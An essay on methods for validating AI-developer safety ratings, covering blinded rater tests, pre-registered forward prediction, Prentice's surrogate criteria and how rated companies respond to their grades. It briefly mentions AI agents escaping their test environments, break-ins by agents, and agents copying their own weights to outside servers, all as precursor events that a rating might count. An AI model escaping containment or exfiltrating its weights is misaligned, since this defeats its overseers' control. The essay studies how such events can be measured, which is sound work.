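Validating a rating requires comparison companies that have not had incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses 1,123 incidents from the AI Incident Database to study, among other things, whether internal monitoring is associated with better compliance. This is a reasonable way to study how companies behave after an incident, but a sample of only incidents can't show whether companies with monitoring have fewer of them.

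Hindsight can bias this experiment before the raters see any files, because a researcher who knows that a valve failed will look for documents about valves. Someone who doesn't know which companies had accidents should therefore assemble each company's file from a fixed list of documents, such as the safety policy, the last two inspection reports and the latest staff survey. The file must leave out documents that came to light only through the accident investigation, because the comparison company had no investigation and its file would be thinner.

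The other danger is that raters will recognise the accident. Removing names, places and dates isn't enough to disguise a famous disaster, because an expert may identify it from the type of plant, so obscure accidents are better. After grading each file, raters should name the company if they think they know it, and the researchers should drop every pair in which someone guesses correctly. Language models are especially risky as graders because their training data may include accounts of the accident, and asking them whether they recognise it isn't a reliable check.

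To check whether the files reveal which companies had accidents, a separate group gets the same files without the safety material, so that only things like industry, size and writing style remain. If this group can identify those companies better than chance, the files contain clues that have nothing to do with risk management.

With 40 pairs, a rater who guessed would give the company that had the accident the worse grade in about 20. The chance of guessing right in 26 or more is 4%, so 26 is a reasonable pass mark. A rater whose true accuracy is 70% would pass about four times in five. With only 20 pairs, the pass mark would be 15, and the same rater would pass only about 42% of the time.

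Passing the test would be good evidence that raters can judge things like who has the authority to stop work and what happens to bad news. The test wouldn't cover indicators that exist only in AI, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It also couldn't give a probability of failure, because the sample would be chosen so that half of the companies had had accidents.

### Forward prediction

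The most direct test is to grade AI developers now and see which fail later. This works only if nobody can adjust the rules after seeing the failures. Before the period begins, the rater should publish the scores, the definition of a failure, the source of the labels, the adjustment for exposure, the statistical test and the closing date. If some of this is confidential, the rater can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file that anyone can later use to check that the file hasn't changed. People who haven't seen the grades should decide which developers failed.

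The definition has to come first because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found, organisations define, categorise and report AI incidents inconsistently.

The source of the labels matters just as much. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues sorted AI incidents into phases like those of an epidemic. For self-driving cars, they compared the phases inferred from the AI Incident Database with the reports that companies must file in California. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.062). They were studying trends in a technology, and a database might be better at identifying which company failed. Still, a forward test that relied only on public reports could easily reject a good rating or accept a bad one.

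The choice of whether to adjust for exposure, meaning how much a system is used, gives an analyst even more room to influence the rating. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely the systems are used, and how often harm occurs for a given amount of use. A developer can have more break-ins in total than a rival but fewer per hour that its agents run, so an analyst who chose between these measures at the end of the analysis would also be choosing which developer rates better.

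Mengesha and colleagues include an "Unclassifiable" category for trends. A forward test needs a similar category, with the conditions for using it set in advance. For example, the test may be inconclusive if developers refuse to disclose how much they run their agents.

With nine developers, one failure can't validate a rating, even if the test is perfectly frozen. If the grades have nothing to do with risk and exactly one developer fails, the chance that it is the one in last place is 1/9, or 11%. A failure by the last-place developer is the best result a rating could get from one failure, but it doesn't meet the usual standard, which requires a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

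When more developers have failed, a simple test is to add up their ranks, with last place as 1, and count how many groups of the same size would have a total at least as low.

| Developers that fail | Best possible result | Probability by chance | Combinations that pass at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last place | 1/9 (11.1%) | None of 9 |
| 2 | Bottom two places | 1/36 (2.8%) | 1 of 36 |
| 3 | Bottom three places | 1/84 (1.2%) | 4 of 84 |

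With two failures, the rating passes only if the two lowest-rated developers are the ones that failed. If the developers in last and third-to-last place failed instead, the probability would be 2/36, or 5.6%, which is too high to pass. With three failures, the rating can be slightly less accurate and still pass. For example, it would pass if the bottom two developers and the one fifth from the bottom failed.

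A good rating would therefore usually fail this test. Suppose that the yearly chance of failure is 5% for each of the top three developers, 10% for each of the middle three and 20% for each of the bottom three, and that they fail independently. After three years, the rating would pass only about 14% of the time. Failing the test would tell us little about whether the rating was good, and the rater should say so before the test starts rather than use it as an excuse afterwards.

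The rating should also have to predict failures better than a simpler measure, such as how much each company ran its agents. All of the break-ins known by late September 2026 involved FLI's top four developers, so a ranking by agent use might well have predicted them better than the grades did. If the grades don't improve a forecast based on agent use, an insurer could skip the 37 indicators behind them.

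A rating that passes the test has predictive validity for the type of failure in the definition, but it might be useless for another type. For the rating to support forecasts as well as rankings, the rater would have to assign a probability to each grade before the test and check those probabilities against many more than three failures.

### Precursors as a substitute

Raters could get many more events by predicting precursors, such as agents that escape their test environment without doing serious harm. Medical researchers similarly measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks, and they call the measurement a surrogate endpoint. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) defined a surrogate as a replacement for the true outcome if a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

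In practice, he requires two main conditions. Let *λ*(*t*) be the rate of the true outcome at time *t*, *S* the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* the treatment:

*λ*(*t* | *S*) ≠ *λ*(*t*)

*λ*(*t* | *S*, *x*) = *λ*(*t* | *S*)

The first line means that the surrogate helps predict the outcome. The second means that once you know the surrogate's history, also knowing the treatment doesn't improve the prediction. Prentice also rules out treatments whose effects on the surrogate happen to cancel exactly, leaving the average risk unchanged. His conditions can also cover exposures other than treatments, so *x* could be a developer's grade, *S* its record of escapes and the outcome a serious failure.

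The second condition could fail if escapes are more dangerous at well-graded developers. Suppose well-graded developers have two escapes a year and badly graded ones have ten. If every escape has a 1% chance of leading to a serious failure, the expected numbers of serious failures are 0.02 and 0.10 a year, and the good grade goes with lower risk. But suppose the well-graded developers have more capable models, so that each of their escapes has a 5% chance of leading to a serious failure. Both groups would then have an expected 0.10 serious failures a year, so the grades would not predict serious failures at all, even though they predict escapes very well.

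Uneven detection breaks the same condition, because developers with identical records of escapes may really have had very different numbers of them.

In medicine, a treatment can improve a surrogate measure without improving the outcome it is meant to predict. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* describes a trial of drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats, in which patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who didn't. Prentice cites a large heart disease prevention trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol differed between the two groups as the researchers had hoped, but deaths from heart disease apparently didn't. He suggests that reducing a risk factor may take a long time to bring its full benefit and may never undo all the earlier damage, and he was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates as a result.

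He also insists that whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a fair substitute for heart disease when we compare two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when we compare two cholesterol drugs. Similarly, escapes might be a fair substitute for serious failures when we compare two ways of isolating agents. They would be a poor substitute for judging whether a company should protect whistleblowers, because that protection could prevent failures that don't involve an escape.

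Defining the precursor involves a trade-off that Prentice describes for breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but strict enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. For AI, "any unauthorised action by an agent" would probably come before most failures involving agents, but it would group trivial events at one company with alarming ones at another. "An agent copies its own weights to an outside server" would be more comparable between companies, but many failures could happen without it.

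Some existing counts mix very different kinds of events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, builds an index from actual harms, lawsuits, and misuse that companies stopped, and it acknowledges that the index doesn't separate near misses from harms. The index may still be good enough for the paper's main finding, that use of AI is growing much faster than incidents, but it would be misleading as a precursor. For example, FLI praises OpenAI for regularly reporting the malicious uses it has disrupted, but an index like this could count each of those reports against OpenAI.

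Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that Prentice's conditions are not straightforward to verify. For AI, checking whether failures depend on the grade once the precursors are known requires a record of failures, and raters use precursors because no such record exists. Prentice thought that data alone would typically not be enough anyway, and that researchers would also need to understand the mechanism. Until there are more failures, an AI rater can show that the grades predict precursors and argue from the mechanism that the precursors lead to failures, but that is a weaker claim than having predicted failures.

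### When companies respond to their grades

A rating that passes every test can still stop working, because the companies it rates read it and respond to it. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings that help investors choose socially responsible companies. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. Companies with poor ratings do tend to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*. Part of the difference may be that dirtier companies had more to cut, but the result is encouraging for anyone who uses ratings to change how companies behave.

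Good ratings may make companies' later performance worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of some of the earliest ESG ratings, from the agency KLD in the early 1990s. Companies that KLD rated favourably went on to perform worse.

The difference in risk that a rating measured shrinks if developers with poor grades improve or those with better grades relax. Suppose developers with an F have a 20% yearly risk of failure when they are graded, and those with a C have a 5% risk. The F group then fixes its worst problems and its risk falls to 12%, while the C group relaxes and its risk rises to 8%. The F group was four times as risky as the C group and is now only one and a half times as risky. The grades were correct when they were given, but they will predict the next year's failures much less well.

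Comparing rated developers with unrated ones wouldn't fully measure how ratings change developers' behavior. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) looked for indirect effects of KLD's environmental ratings, such as whether companies responded more strongly when more of their peers were rated. AI developers watch one another closely, so a developer that FLI leaves out may still change its policies after seeing a competitor get an F.

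The emissions research has an advantage that AI raters lack, because the outcome is pollution and not a document about pollution. An AI developer could respond to a bad grade by hiring a security team or by hiring someone to write about security. Repeating the evidence test can distinguish the two. In this invented example, a developer's public score rises by 20 points after a bad grade:

| | Public score | Audit score | Gap |
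|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grade | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Afterwards, with real improvement | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Afterwards, with better paperwork | 50 | 27 | 23 |

If the gap widens, the developer has mostly learned what the rater likes to read. The public score is then weaker evidence than before, even though the document is longer and clearer.

Raters make it easy for developers to learn what to write for a better grade, often for good reasons. Stelling and colleagues publish their complete method and keep it fixed over time, so that others can replicate the scores and measure the industry's progress. FLI also changes few of its indicators between editions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. A rater could keep most indicators public and fixed but also score a few hidden ones, reveal them after the grades come out, and replace them in the next edition.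 If a developer improves on the public indicators but not on the hidden ones, the improvement is probably narrower than its grade suggests.

Raters could also keep a second set of scores sealed until the end of a forward test, since a developer can't respond to a grade it hasn't seen. When all nine developers also get public grades, sealed scores wouldn't remove the effect of being rated, but a rater could use them for companies that are too small for the published index and don't expect a grade yet. Those companies might still copy their larger rivals, and they would probably have few serious failures of their own. The practical way to validate a published rating is to test each edition only over a short period, such as the year after it appears, and to treat a pass as evidence about that edition rather than a permanent property of the method.
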